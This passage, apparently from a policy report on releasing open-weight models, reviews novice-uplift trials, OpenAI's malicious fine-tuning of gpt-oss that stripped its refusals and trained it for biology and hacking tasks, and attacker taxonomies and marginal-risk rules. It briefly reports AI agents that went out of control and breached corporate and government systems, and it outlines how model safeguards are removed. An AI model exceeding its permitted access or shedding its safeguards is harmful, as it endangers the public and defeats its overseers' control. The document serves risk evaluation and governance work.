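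The trial was also less sensitive than its designers had hoped. They had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues can fairly say they found no enormous effect, but they could easily have missed a moderate one.

Romero-Severson and colleagues had run a pilot with the same comparison at Los Alamos, in which staff who had never worked in a laboratory tried to get bacteria to take up new DNA. Hong and colleagues group it with earlier hands-on studies that were very small or short, so it is more useful as practice in running such trials than as evidence about AI.

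AI helped novices far more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest and no lab work. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and the low end of the confidence interval was 2.63 times.

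Amazon tested an intermediate step, planning. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either a search engine or an unreleased Amazon model. Most played a lone attacker with $7,500. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The model gave what the researchers called material uplift for radiological attacks, but not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones.

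The rule for material uplift was fairly strict. An improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. In the chemical domain, AI improved the practical side of revised plans, but the improvement didn't meet the full rule. A cautious developer might give that result more weight than Amazon does in its summary.

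Amazon then trained the model against the radiological problem, updated its content moderation and repeated the test, and the model fell below the threshold. This would be harder with an open model, because the content moderation would not come with downloaded weights.

At least one trial has tested an American open-weight model. Reflection AI, a start-up, released its first model, Beam, in November. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices using Beam with novices using the Chinese open model Kimi K3. The trial had 20 participants and no laboratory work. It found no statistically significant difference, but with so few people, only a huge difference would have been significant. It also answers a narrower question than the other trials, because it can show whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3 but not whether either helps more than the internet.

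### What a trial can and cannot show about weapons

Chan and colleagues reasonably conclude from this literature that uplift exists but mostly affects digital tasks, while hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier. They also report a dissenting analysis in which researchers argue that the barrier is overstated and show that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from manufactured DNA. The two positions are partly compatible, because Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could get good instructions from a model and follow them, which is harder than showing that a model can produce them.

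A laboratory trial is best at measuring averages, such as whether ordinary novices do better at a particular task when given a particular model for a set time. It is much worse at detecting an effect that occurs in only a few people. Suppose AI makes the difference between failure and success for one novice in a hundred. A group of 77 would have a 46% chance of containing no such person, and if it contained one or two, researchers could not distinguish their success from luck. Yet that rate would be alarming for a model that a million people download.

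The Cambridge trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory, and they didn't have to obtain materials, connect the tasks into one project or avoid attention. An attacker would have to do all of that and then turn a virus into a weapon. But the participants worked only four hours a day for eight weeks and couldn't study at home, while a determined attacker could spend a year on it.

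The models are also out of date. They were the best closed models of mid-2025, and open models trail closed ones by only months, so the strongest open models of late 2026 are probably better than any the participants used. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trials are good evidence that the AI of 2025 did not give typical students a virologist's skills, and supporters of open release are right to cite them against confident claims that it did. But they don't rule out serious help to a few people. Companies with far larger testing budgets have had the same difficulty. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to make biological weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that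 Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. A releaser of open weights who can't rule out a danger has to rely on safeguards inside the model, or wait.

### Misuse of open models so far

Most public evidence about AI in real cyberattacks comes from the companies that run closed models, because they have the logs. Bengio and colleagues say these companies' security analyses show criminals and state-associated groups using AI to assist their operations. No such logs exist for a model on an attacker's own machine. Investigators usually learn that an attacker used an open model only if the malware contains traces of it, so there are probably more cases than the known ones.

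In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, documented malware called LAMEHUG, which attackers had emailed to government officials. The malware used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family to write commands for collecting information and documents from infected computers. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. The attackers reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so in this case Hugging Face could have noticed them and cut off their access. The commands were routine, and a competent hacker could have written them by hand.

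A month later the security firm ESET announced that it had found ransomware built around gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. The two cases show that attackers can build open models into malware and that at least one group has done so, but they are poor evidence that open models have made attacks much worse.

The more worrying evidence from 2026 is about closed models. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google went out of control and breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia, according to Pazzanese. The breaches were accidental, but they show what the strongest models can do to real networks. If an open model reaches the same level, anyone will be able to use it to attack a target they choose.

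Terrorists also use AI, though mostly for ordinary purposes as far as anyone knows. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026), who also co-wrote the Belfer Center study, reports that Boko Haram has built AI into its combat and daily operations. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will exploit AI as it spreads through everyday software, above all for propaganda and recruitment, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". In October 2026, Casper and his co-authors still described the first major AI-enabled attack as a future event. That is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the risk from a model released next month that is better than all earlier open models.

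### From evidence to a list of attackers

Whether a model could help someone build a weapon is too vague a question to test unless it specifies who that person is. Developers often don't. James Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies that twelve frontier developers had published by April 2026. The start-up Magic was unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Meta wrote of "low and moderate skill actors" in its passages on weapons. Nvidia described no attacker, although it publishes open weights. Chinese open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published nothing on the subject.

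Zhang proposes that developers describe each attacker by six attributes before testing. Infrastructure has four levels, and the other five attributes have five each. The last column of the table below gives one test design choice that each attribute can determine.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level | What it can settle in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Types requests into existing tools | Makes breakthroughs in the field | How far testers modify the model |
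| Knowledge of the harmful subject | None | Intuitive mastery | Whom to recruit, and which steps to give them in advance |
| Organisation | One to four people who do everything | An institution of 100 or more | Whether testers work alone or as a team |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities | Which equipment testers may use |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | How much computing testers may buy |
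| Time | Under a day | Over six months | How long a test runs and how many attempts it allows |

Computers that an attacker already controls count as infrastructure, and computers they could buy or rent count as money, so computing power has no row of its own. Zhang puts a set of specialised chips for fine-tuning an open model in the $50,000 to $1 million band.

Zhang bases the bands partly on what past attackers spent. In a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than about $50,000 in today's money. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. A releaser who tests only against the typical plot can therefore use a small budget, but will miss the rare group that has come closest to the harms in question. Zhang admits that there is little data at the top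 of the scale, and his taxonomy is a master's project, so a releaser should treat the boundaries as a starting point.

One of Zhang's two worked examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, can use a university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and is prepared to spend months. This person already knows the science, so testing whether the model can answer virology questions would not measure the relevant risk. Zhang suggests recruiting people with expertise, such as doctoral researchers, and measuring whether the model helps them plan. The other example is a criminal group of five with rented hacking tools, up to $1 million and about a week. They are good with AI but know little about their target, so testers should measure whether the model speeds up their research and lets them use attack methods they otherwise couldn't.

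Every trial described above recruited novices, so the published trials are least informative about the graduate researcher, who is perhaps the most worrying lone attacker. Chan and colleagues think that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. They consider insiders a separate danger because insiders can get around the usual checks. They expect states to gain less in relative terms because states already have experts and laboratories. A releaser could reasonably give states lower priority, though a small gain to a large programme may still matter.

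The taxonomy needs one change for open weights. Zhang suggests matching the tests to the attacker's skill with AI. Testers would try only clever prompts when simulating an unskilled attacker, and would fine-tune the model only when simulating an expert. This makes sense for a closed model, but with an open one, a single expert can remove the safeguards and share the result. Casper's count of 7,000 modified models suggests that this happens routinely. A releaser should therefore assume that every attacker, however unskilled, has a copy of the model without its refusals, and use the other five attributes to judge what that attacker can do with it.

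The releaser should also write the list before seeing any results. Zhang compares this to medical trials, where researchers commit to an analysis plan in advance so that they can't choose a flattering one later. A company that has already announced a release date will be tempted, after the tests, to limit the list to attackers its model failed to help.

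## Testing the worst case by fine-tuning for misuse

After a developer lists the attackers it worries about, it has to estimate what its model could help the most capable of them do. Google, Meta and other companies that published earlier open models mostly reported how often the models, as released, refused unsafe requests.

OpenAI ran a harsher test before it published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, on 5 August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "malicious fine-tuning" and applied the method to the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in biology and hacking.

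OpenAI had already recommended similar testing during NTIA's consultation on open weights, saying that testers should try the modifications a malicious party could feasibly make. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) quotes that comment. OpenAI also tracks a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research. The researchers left it out of the fine-tuning because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level and had already been trained heavily on related tasks, so a little more training was unlikely to change much.

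### The attacker and the training

OpenAI assumed an attacker who knows how to train AI models, can run large training jobs, can collect specialised data on harmful subjects, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of further training on an existing one. The budget falls in the second-highest of five bands on James Zhang's scale of attackers' funds, well above the cost of most terrorist plots.

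This attacker's main handicap compared with a company like OpenAI is knowing less about how to train a model like gpt-oss-120b. Money may be a smaller difference. OpenAI says training the model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum.

The researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, is rewarded for good results, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that was rewarded. Few attackers could match the software they used, which OpenAI also uses for its own reasoning models.

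OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero. With mild tuning of the training settings, the model kept its scores on general tests such as graduate-level science questions. Earlier researchers had removed safeguards from other open models by simpler means, so this part of the attack does not need OpenAI's resources.

For biology, the researchers also trained the model to use a web browser while it reasoned, because browsing had substantially raised the scores of earlier OpenAI models on biology tests. They trained it on biology problems too, some public and some that OpenAI had built, partly with outside experts. In early experiments the model was furthest behind human experts at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team made extra exercises on this. Wallace and colleagues point out that assembling some of this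 material probably takes more expertise than a novice has, so the test tends to overestimate what a novice could do alone. A novice would not need that expertise if one expert did the work and posted the result online.

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, hacking-competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program, or cracks some code, to find hidden text. The model worked on an isolated computer with standard security tools and a browser. Because solutions to many of these puzzles are online, the researchers blocked the websites that carried them and any page containing an answer. They saw no cheating. They kept the professional-level challenges out of training and used them for the final test.

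OpenAI has not released the fine-tuned models, and it described the training only in outline to avoid instructing attackers. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the experiment exactly. Keeping a dangerous model private justifies this limitation, but it also makes outside review more important.

### Biology scores

The company used four main biology tests of its own, some of which it built with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific:

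- Gryphon Free Response has long-form questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release. An AI grader marks the answers against detailed expert rubrics.
- Biorisk Tacit Knowledge is a multiple-choice test of things that people in the field know but seldom write down.
- ProtocolQA has 108 short-answer questions, each about a published laboratory procedure with a serious mistake in it.
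- TroubleshootingBench, new for this study, has 52 questions about procedures that scientists with PhDs had used themselves and that are not online.

OpenAI published most of the scores as charts. The website Paper Notes lists them as numbers in an unofficial summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, and for three of the tests the numbers fit what the researchers wrote about their charts. The table below gives the scores for those three tests, in per cent. OpenAI o3 was one of the company's strongest closed models at the time. DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all Chinese, were the leading open models.

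| Model | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, original | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed, with browsing | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| gpt-oss, full biology training | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
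| Kimi K2 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The researchers tested the Chinese models without a browser or malicious fine-tuning. When a model refused to answer, they used trick prompts and asked repeatedly.

The original gpt-oss scored zero on the Gryphon test because it refused every question. Removing the refusals alone raised its score to 62.5%, so the model already had the knowledge. Browsing and biology training together added nine points. The whole programme barely improved results on the two troubleshooting tests. It gained 1.7 points over the original model on ProtocolQA, or about two questions out of 108, and between one and two questions out of 52 on TroubleshootingBench. Removing the refusals lowered the ProtocolQA score by four points. The model had never refused those questions, so the drop is probably noise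 or slight damage from the extra training. Small differences in this table therefore deserve little weight.

The human scores also need careful interpretation. Wallace and colleagues describe 54% on ProtocolQA as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, or one who does better than four in five. In the model card, OpenAI calls the same figure a consensus baseline and gives 42% as the median for its 19 experts. The TroubleshootingBench figure is the 80th percentile score among 12 experts.

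Wallace and colleagues report that fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 and about the same as Kimi K2 on the Tacit Knowledge test. In the model card, o3 scores highest. The results may differ because Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, while the model card covers the released one. All the models compared in the model card beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%. None beat 80%, the experts' score when their most common answer is counted as their joint answer.

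SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped OpenAI run four more tests, covering work with dangerous human pathogens, general molecular biology, virology troubleshooting, and expertise that only a handful of specialists have. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that appears to run on DeepSeek R1. OpenAI used it because it had no version of R1 that could browse. Human experts average 22% on the virology test, but they answered questions with images, while the models answered a text-only selection. SecureBio also gave gpt-oss design tasks and probed it by hand, and found it less reliable and thorough than o3.

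### Cybersecurity scores

The cybersecurity training mostly failed. On the professional challenges, with 12 attempts at each, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI had no human baseline, though the researchers expected a security professional could solve most of the challenges.

The researchers also tested the models on five cyber ranges, which are small simulated networks where an attacker has to link several steps, such as finding a flaw in a shopping site and using stolen passwords to move to another machine. They expected a professional to solve all five. Every model scored zero without help. Wallace and colleagues suggest that hints produced some successes, but OpenAI reports in the model card that no model solved any range even with hints.

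The small gain has plausible explanations. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing had helped in biology, but here the fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, and gave up on promising approaches too early, problems that have little to do with hacking.

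The researchers then tried other ways to raise the scores, including training on successful solutions from a stronger model and letting gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. None gained more than four points. They also estimated how much an attacker could gain by simply trying again, fitting the results to a formula for the share of challenges solved after *k* attempts:

share solved = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

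Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt. If α is 1, attempts are independent; if it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each new attempt helps less. On this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. OpenAI's standard procedure was 16 attempts per challenge, so 367 is a long extrapolation. Even so, hundreds of noisy attempts against a live system would probably alert its owner, while someone searching copied source code for flaws can fail hundreds of times in private.

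In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3 and tested none of the Chinese open models. The study therefore provides much less evidence about how gpt-oss compares with other open models in cybersecurity than in biology.

### What "High" means and who decided

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. A model has "High" capability if it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, towards creating a known biological threat. Nineteen days before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI published a system card for ChatGPT Agent, a closed product that it treated as High in biology.

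OpenAI first checked the original gpt-oss-120b and found that it fell below the company's indicative thresholds for High capability in all three categories. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the malicious fine-tuning and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning with the company's best methods.

The model card gives the main reasons. The fine-tuned model did well on written biology questions, including ones about causing harm, but fell short at finding faults in complex procedures. It also handles only text, which limits its use in a laboratory, where people need to interpret what they see. OpenAI judged it comparable at hacking to o3, which the company had already rated below High. OpenAI also said that existing open models came close to gpt-oss in biology, and counted this in favour of release.

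The biology argument from faulty procedures is stronger than the text-only one. A novice who can't tell why an experiment failed is likely to get stuck, as most participants in the Cambridge trial did. An attacker could get around the text-only limit by having another model describe a photograph and passing the description to gpt-oss.

There is a larger gap between the definition and the evidence. High capability in biology depends on what novices can do with the model, but the study involved no novices and no laboratory work. The researchers measured how well the model answers questions and left the advisory group to infer the uplift. They acknowledge that most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for steps that might hold an attacker back, and say they did not set out to make a final ruling on the risk.

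The researchers' stated conclusion has shifted slightly. In 2025 they wrote that the results had "contributed to our decision to release the model". The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* says the results led them to believe that the net new harm from release "is limited". Question-and-answer tests support this claim about real-world harm less directly than they support a ranking of models.

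### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside parties to check its method before release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In October 2025 METR published an account of its part.

METR first saw an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of a fine-tuned model at work. The results and transcripts were from o4-mini, a smaller closed OpenAI model on which the company had tried out the method. METR and the other reviewers then questioned the researchers in a meeting that OpenAI says lasted an hour. METR gave its advice before seeing any results for gpt-oss, early enough for OpenAI to act on it. It later read the published study to see what had changed.

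OpenAI limited the advice it wanted. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, improve the fine-tuning or the tests, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR made 17 and marked six as urgent. OpenAI responded to the urgent ones as follows:

- METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version had overstated performance, and OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models.
- METR wanted training material that was more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added exercises with planted mistakes.
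- OpenAI published charts showing whether more computing or more attempts at test time raised the scores, as METR had asked.
- It spelled out the attacker's assumed skills, data and computing power.
- It separated failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability.
- METR also asked for clear criteria for rating a model High, with reasons. OpenAI explained why it used ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria.

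OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted. METR counts eight because it considers the request for criteria only partly met. Across all the reviewers, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations. For example, it built TroubleshootingBench after reviewers asked for a troubleshooting test that models could not have seen in training.

OpenAI turned down some urgent recommendations, including one to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. The company replied that nothing else gave the same signal. It also declined to calculate how well an open model could answer questions that a stronger closed model refuses. OpenAI argued that closed models rarely refuse its mostly harmless test questions, so the exercise would reveal little. That may be true of the tests, but an attacker would ask harmful questions and have good reason to combine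 models this way.

The disagreement over criteria matters most. When METR raised it again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them, or how it had registered them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, but not what score would have stopped the release. Keeping the thresholds private prevents outsiders from training a model to score just below them, but OpenAI is most likely to be tempted to do that, and it already knows the thresholds.

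METR said it had not assessed the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It checked whether OpenAI had explained its thresholds, but was not asked to judge whether they were right. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publishes the new weights. Someone who downloaded those weights for free would start with a better model than the one OpenAI had tested.

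The review was also less independent than an ordinary academic one. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR edited its passage about the High threshold to remove a reference to changes between the study's confidential draft and the published version. METR says its conclusions stayed the same. A releaser can fairly cite the review as evidence that OpenAI improved its test, but not as METR's endorsement of the release.

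### How the test can mislead

A low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Wallace and colleagues name several things they could have done better. Their training sets were fairly small, with many cryptography puzzles and no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, although other researchers have had better results by splitting a hacking task among several AI agents. They also did not put back the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

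The researchers have partial evidence that the last omission made little difference. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but not when it trained o4-mini, which is about as good on general tests. After the researchers removed o4-mini's refusals, the two models did about equally well in biology. An attacker might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on the biology texts that were left out. But the comparison involves two different models, and nobody reported trying that training on gpt-oss itself.

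Whether OpenAI's effort was enough depends on the attacker. It was surely more than a typical criminal could manage, so for most of the attackers a releaser considers, the test is more likely to overstate the danger than understate it. A government laboratory with better data and a year to work might do better than OpenAI. Readers of such a study can check for charts of scores against training effort. If scores are still rising when training stops, the testers have not found the highest score the model could reach.

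Some tests are too easy to separate a fairly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. The Gryphon questions no longer do so, because every model without refusals scored more than three times the expert baseline. OpenAI has stopped reporting high-school hacking challenges for the same reason. Its biology rating depends heavily on the tests that models still fail, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, which have 160 questions in total.

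The cyber ranges were too hard to be informative. If every model scores zero, a real improvement from fine-tuning could go unnoticed. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation, and a model that fails 30 times in a row could still have a true success rate of nearly 10%. A good set of tests would have included some of intermediate difficulty to reveal partial progress.

Using o3 as a yardstick also assumes that o3 is correctly rated below High. The argument is that fine-tuned gpt-oss is generally no better than o3, so it is below High too. But METR describes o3 as close to the threshold. The model had beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. In the table, it was about 16 questions short of the higher ProtocolQA baseline but only three short of the median expert. With a different baseline or slightly easier questions, o3 might not have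 been clearly behind on any of the four tests. TroubleshootingBench gives some independent support for the rating, because o3 also falls short of its expert baseline.

A mistake about o3's risks would also have been less serious for OpenAI than one about gpt-oss, which it could not withdraw after release. A developer that judges an open-weight model's risks against those of a closed model should therefore leave a wider safety margin than the closed model needed.

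This kind of baseline is also harder to find now. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) announced that the company was treating all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. A company that found its new open model slightly weaker than one of these would learn almost nothing about whether the open model was safe. The company could keep using o3 for comparison, but it would be better to set a threshold based on what the model can do and publish it before testing.

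Even a well-run test becomes less reliable over time. Better software around the model might partly fix the problems that held gpt-oss back in hacking, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Attackers will also have stronger models whose output they can use for training, a method called distillation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described distillation as a safety issue and expressed particular concern about written reasoning that could help with cyberattacks. OpenAI had tried something similar on gpt-oss in 2025, using solutions from a predecessor of o3, without success. Output from the much better models of 2026 might work better, though some of the difficulty could lie in gpt-oss itself.

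A releaser cannot solve this by testing longer before publication, because the tools do not exist yet, but it can repeat the test every six or twelve months with the best tools available. A bad result would give defenders some warning and show how much safety margin to leave in the next release. Attackers will often have moved on to newer models by then, which is a reason to spend more on testing new releases than old ones. The warning would still be useful if a new tool improved many old models at once.

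### Other American releasers

No other American releaser has published a well-known test of this kind since August 2025, though a little-noticed model card may include a smaller one. Reflection AI's novice trial with Beam measured something else.

Outside researchers have done some of this testing on models that were already public. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues provide free software that measures how much more dangerous a model becomes once someone removes its safeguards. They ran it on Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and tested biological, chemical and cyber abilities. Removing the safeguards increased the danger more in larger models. A company that tests a small model and publishes a large one from the same family will therefore probably underestimate the danger.

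Cost is probably one reason more developers haven't published results from such tests. Few have OpenAI's training software, in-house biology data or experts on call, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that there is still little research on safety tools for open-weight models. Some developers may also fear embarrassment, since a company that publishes a bad result has to explain why it released the model anyway.

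The cost of OpenAI's test doesn't justify doing no testing, because most of the improvement in biology came from two cheap steps, removing the refusals and adding a browser. A smaller developer could do both, run the public tests, and ask an outside group to check the results for far less than a seven-figure sum. But it would have to be more careful than OpenAI about skipping the expensive part. Gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left relatively little for an attacker to add, and a model with less training could improve much more in an attacker's hands.

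## Choosing the comparison: marginal risk and Chinese open models

Before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the High threshold. It also asked whether the release would advance what open models could already do in biology. Other companies' releases largely determine the answer to the second question but don't affect the first. In August 2025 the strongest open models came from China, so Chinese models became the baseline for judging an American release.

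Competition with China could weaken the standard for release through this second question. If a company may publish any model that adds little risk beyond the best existing open model, each strong Chinese release allows it to publish something more dangerous than before. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the company makes the comparison and whether it also keeps a limit on risk that stays the same whatever its rivals release.

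### A moving baseline and a fixed one

Marginal risk and an absolute limit both compare the world with a new model to the world without it. They differ in the tools that attackers are assumed to have already. If R(X) is the risk of severe harm when attackers have the tools X, then the marginal risk of a new model is

R(today's tools + new model) − R(today's tools)

and an absolute limit L requires that

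R(fixed baseline + new model) − R(fixed baseline) ≤ L.

If the baseline is today's tools, it includes every Chinese model that anyone can download. The fixed baseline is usually a world without capable AI, so a Chinese release does not change it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a fixed baseline for its High threshold in biology. It measures the help a model gives novices against unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021". A company using this baseline therefore cannot bring its model below that threshold by showing that DeepSeek's model gives the same help.

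The argument for considering marginal risk is that if attackers can already download a model with some dangerous ability, withholding an equally capable one protects nobody and deprives everyone else of a useful tool. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for its earlier releases, because the company could do little about misuse after releasing the weights.

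But permanence is also a reason for a fixed limit, since a company that misjudges the comparison cannot correct the mistake. *Beyond the Binary*, which proposes several levels of access between fully open and fully closed, recommends that decisions rest on demonstrated safety and "not on ideology or precedent". A marginal-risk argument relies partly on precedent, because it depends on someone else having already published a similar model, which may have been a mistake.

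### What the gpt-oss comparison showed

Wallace and colleagues compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with three Chinese models in biology and concluded that the fine-tuned model posed "a minimal marginal risk". Their evidence was somewhat mixed. The Chinese models did about as well on written questions about biological threats, but even the original gpt-oss beat all three on TroubleshootingBench, which tests the ability to find faults in laboratory procedures. The lead was only a few points but statistically significant, and OpenAI had treated finding such faults as an important remaining obstacle for novices.

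The researchers did not fine-tune the Chinese models or give them the same tools, because they lacked the capacity to do so for every rival. This understates what attackers could already get from Chinese models and so overstates what gpt-oss added, which errs on the side of caution. A company that worked harder on its rivals' models than on its own would understate what its own model added, and readers might not notice unless it reported how much training each model received.

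The comparison also started to go out of date before OpenAI had finished it. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had completed its analysis, so SecureBio's four extra tests cover only one of the three Chinese models. A developer can't avoid this problem completely, but it can state when it made the comparison and check for new models shortly before publication.

Test scores miss some differences between models. Wallace and colleagues mention that one model may be easier to fine-tune or run than another, or may make things up less often. A new American model might have the same biology scores as a Chinese one but run on a single computer, where the Chinese model needs a rack of them. Comparing their scores would show no added risk, even though the American model could greatly help an attacker with little money.

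### Clauses about rivals' releases

The gpt-oss decision concerned a model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. OpenAI also has a rule for more dangerous models. Under the heading "Marginal risk", the Preparedness Framework covers the possibility that another frontier developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself in the same area, under three conditions:

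- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists the clause among the main changes. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled it out. The conditions make the clause stricter than the phrase "we may adjust our requirements" suggests, and the public acknowledgement guards against OpenAI quietly relaxing its requirements.

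The conditions work less well for open weights. An open Chinese model may have no safeguards beyond refusals that users can train away, so an American model with refusals that are slightly harder to remove would be "more protective". The main constraint is then the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself, again by asking how much its model adds to what already exists.

Rivals can also affect a decision less visibly. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, the framework lists "baseline risk from other deployments" among the things it considers. The group looks at other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and at any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI does not commit to acknowledging this step publicly. A Chinese release could therefore make the group more willing to approve an American one without anyone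 formally using the marginal-risk clause.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause so far. It would have had to announce the change, and it didn't need the clause for gpt-oss. The Preparedness Framework remains in force, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's and the EU's rules, describes it as the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks. But Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) studied which actions the Preparedness Framework requires and which it only allows, and concluded, in the words of their title, that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. On that reading, the clause adds one more exception to promises that were already fairly weak.

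Anthropic's October 2024 scaling policy had a similar clause, under which the company might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without them. Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, so the clause matters less here than Meta's rules.

Meta's April 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has no such clause, but Meta does compare each new model with others. At the start of a project, it picks a "reference class" of similar models, its own and other companies', and uses them to anticipate risks and choose tests. The reference class does not by itself make a dangerous result acceptable. Meta then publishes the comparison. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, for instance, compares that model with both Meta's thresholds and other model families.

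Meta's earlier framework, from February 2025, made it easier to use a rival's model as an excuse. Its main standard was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a company could argue that no model does if an equally good one is free to download. In 2026 Meta changed the standard to whether a model could "substantially contribute", meaning be a material factor in the outcome. A dangerous model can be a material factor even if another is already available. But the same revision loosened Meta's promise not to release models above its High threshold. Meta now allows deployment if safeguards bring the risk back down.

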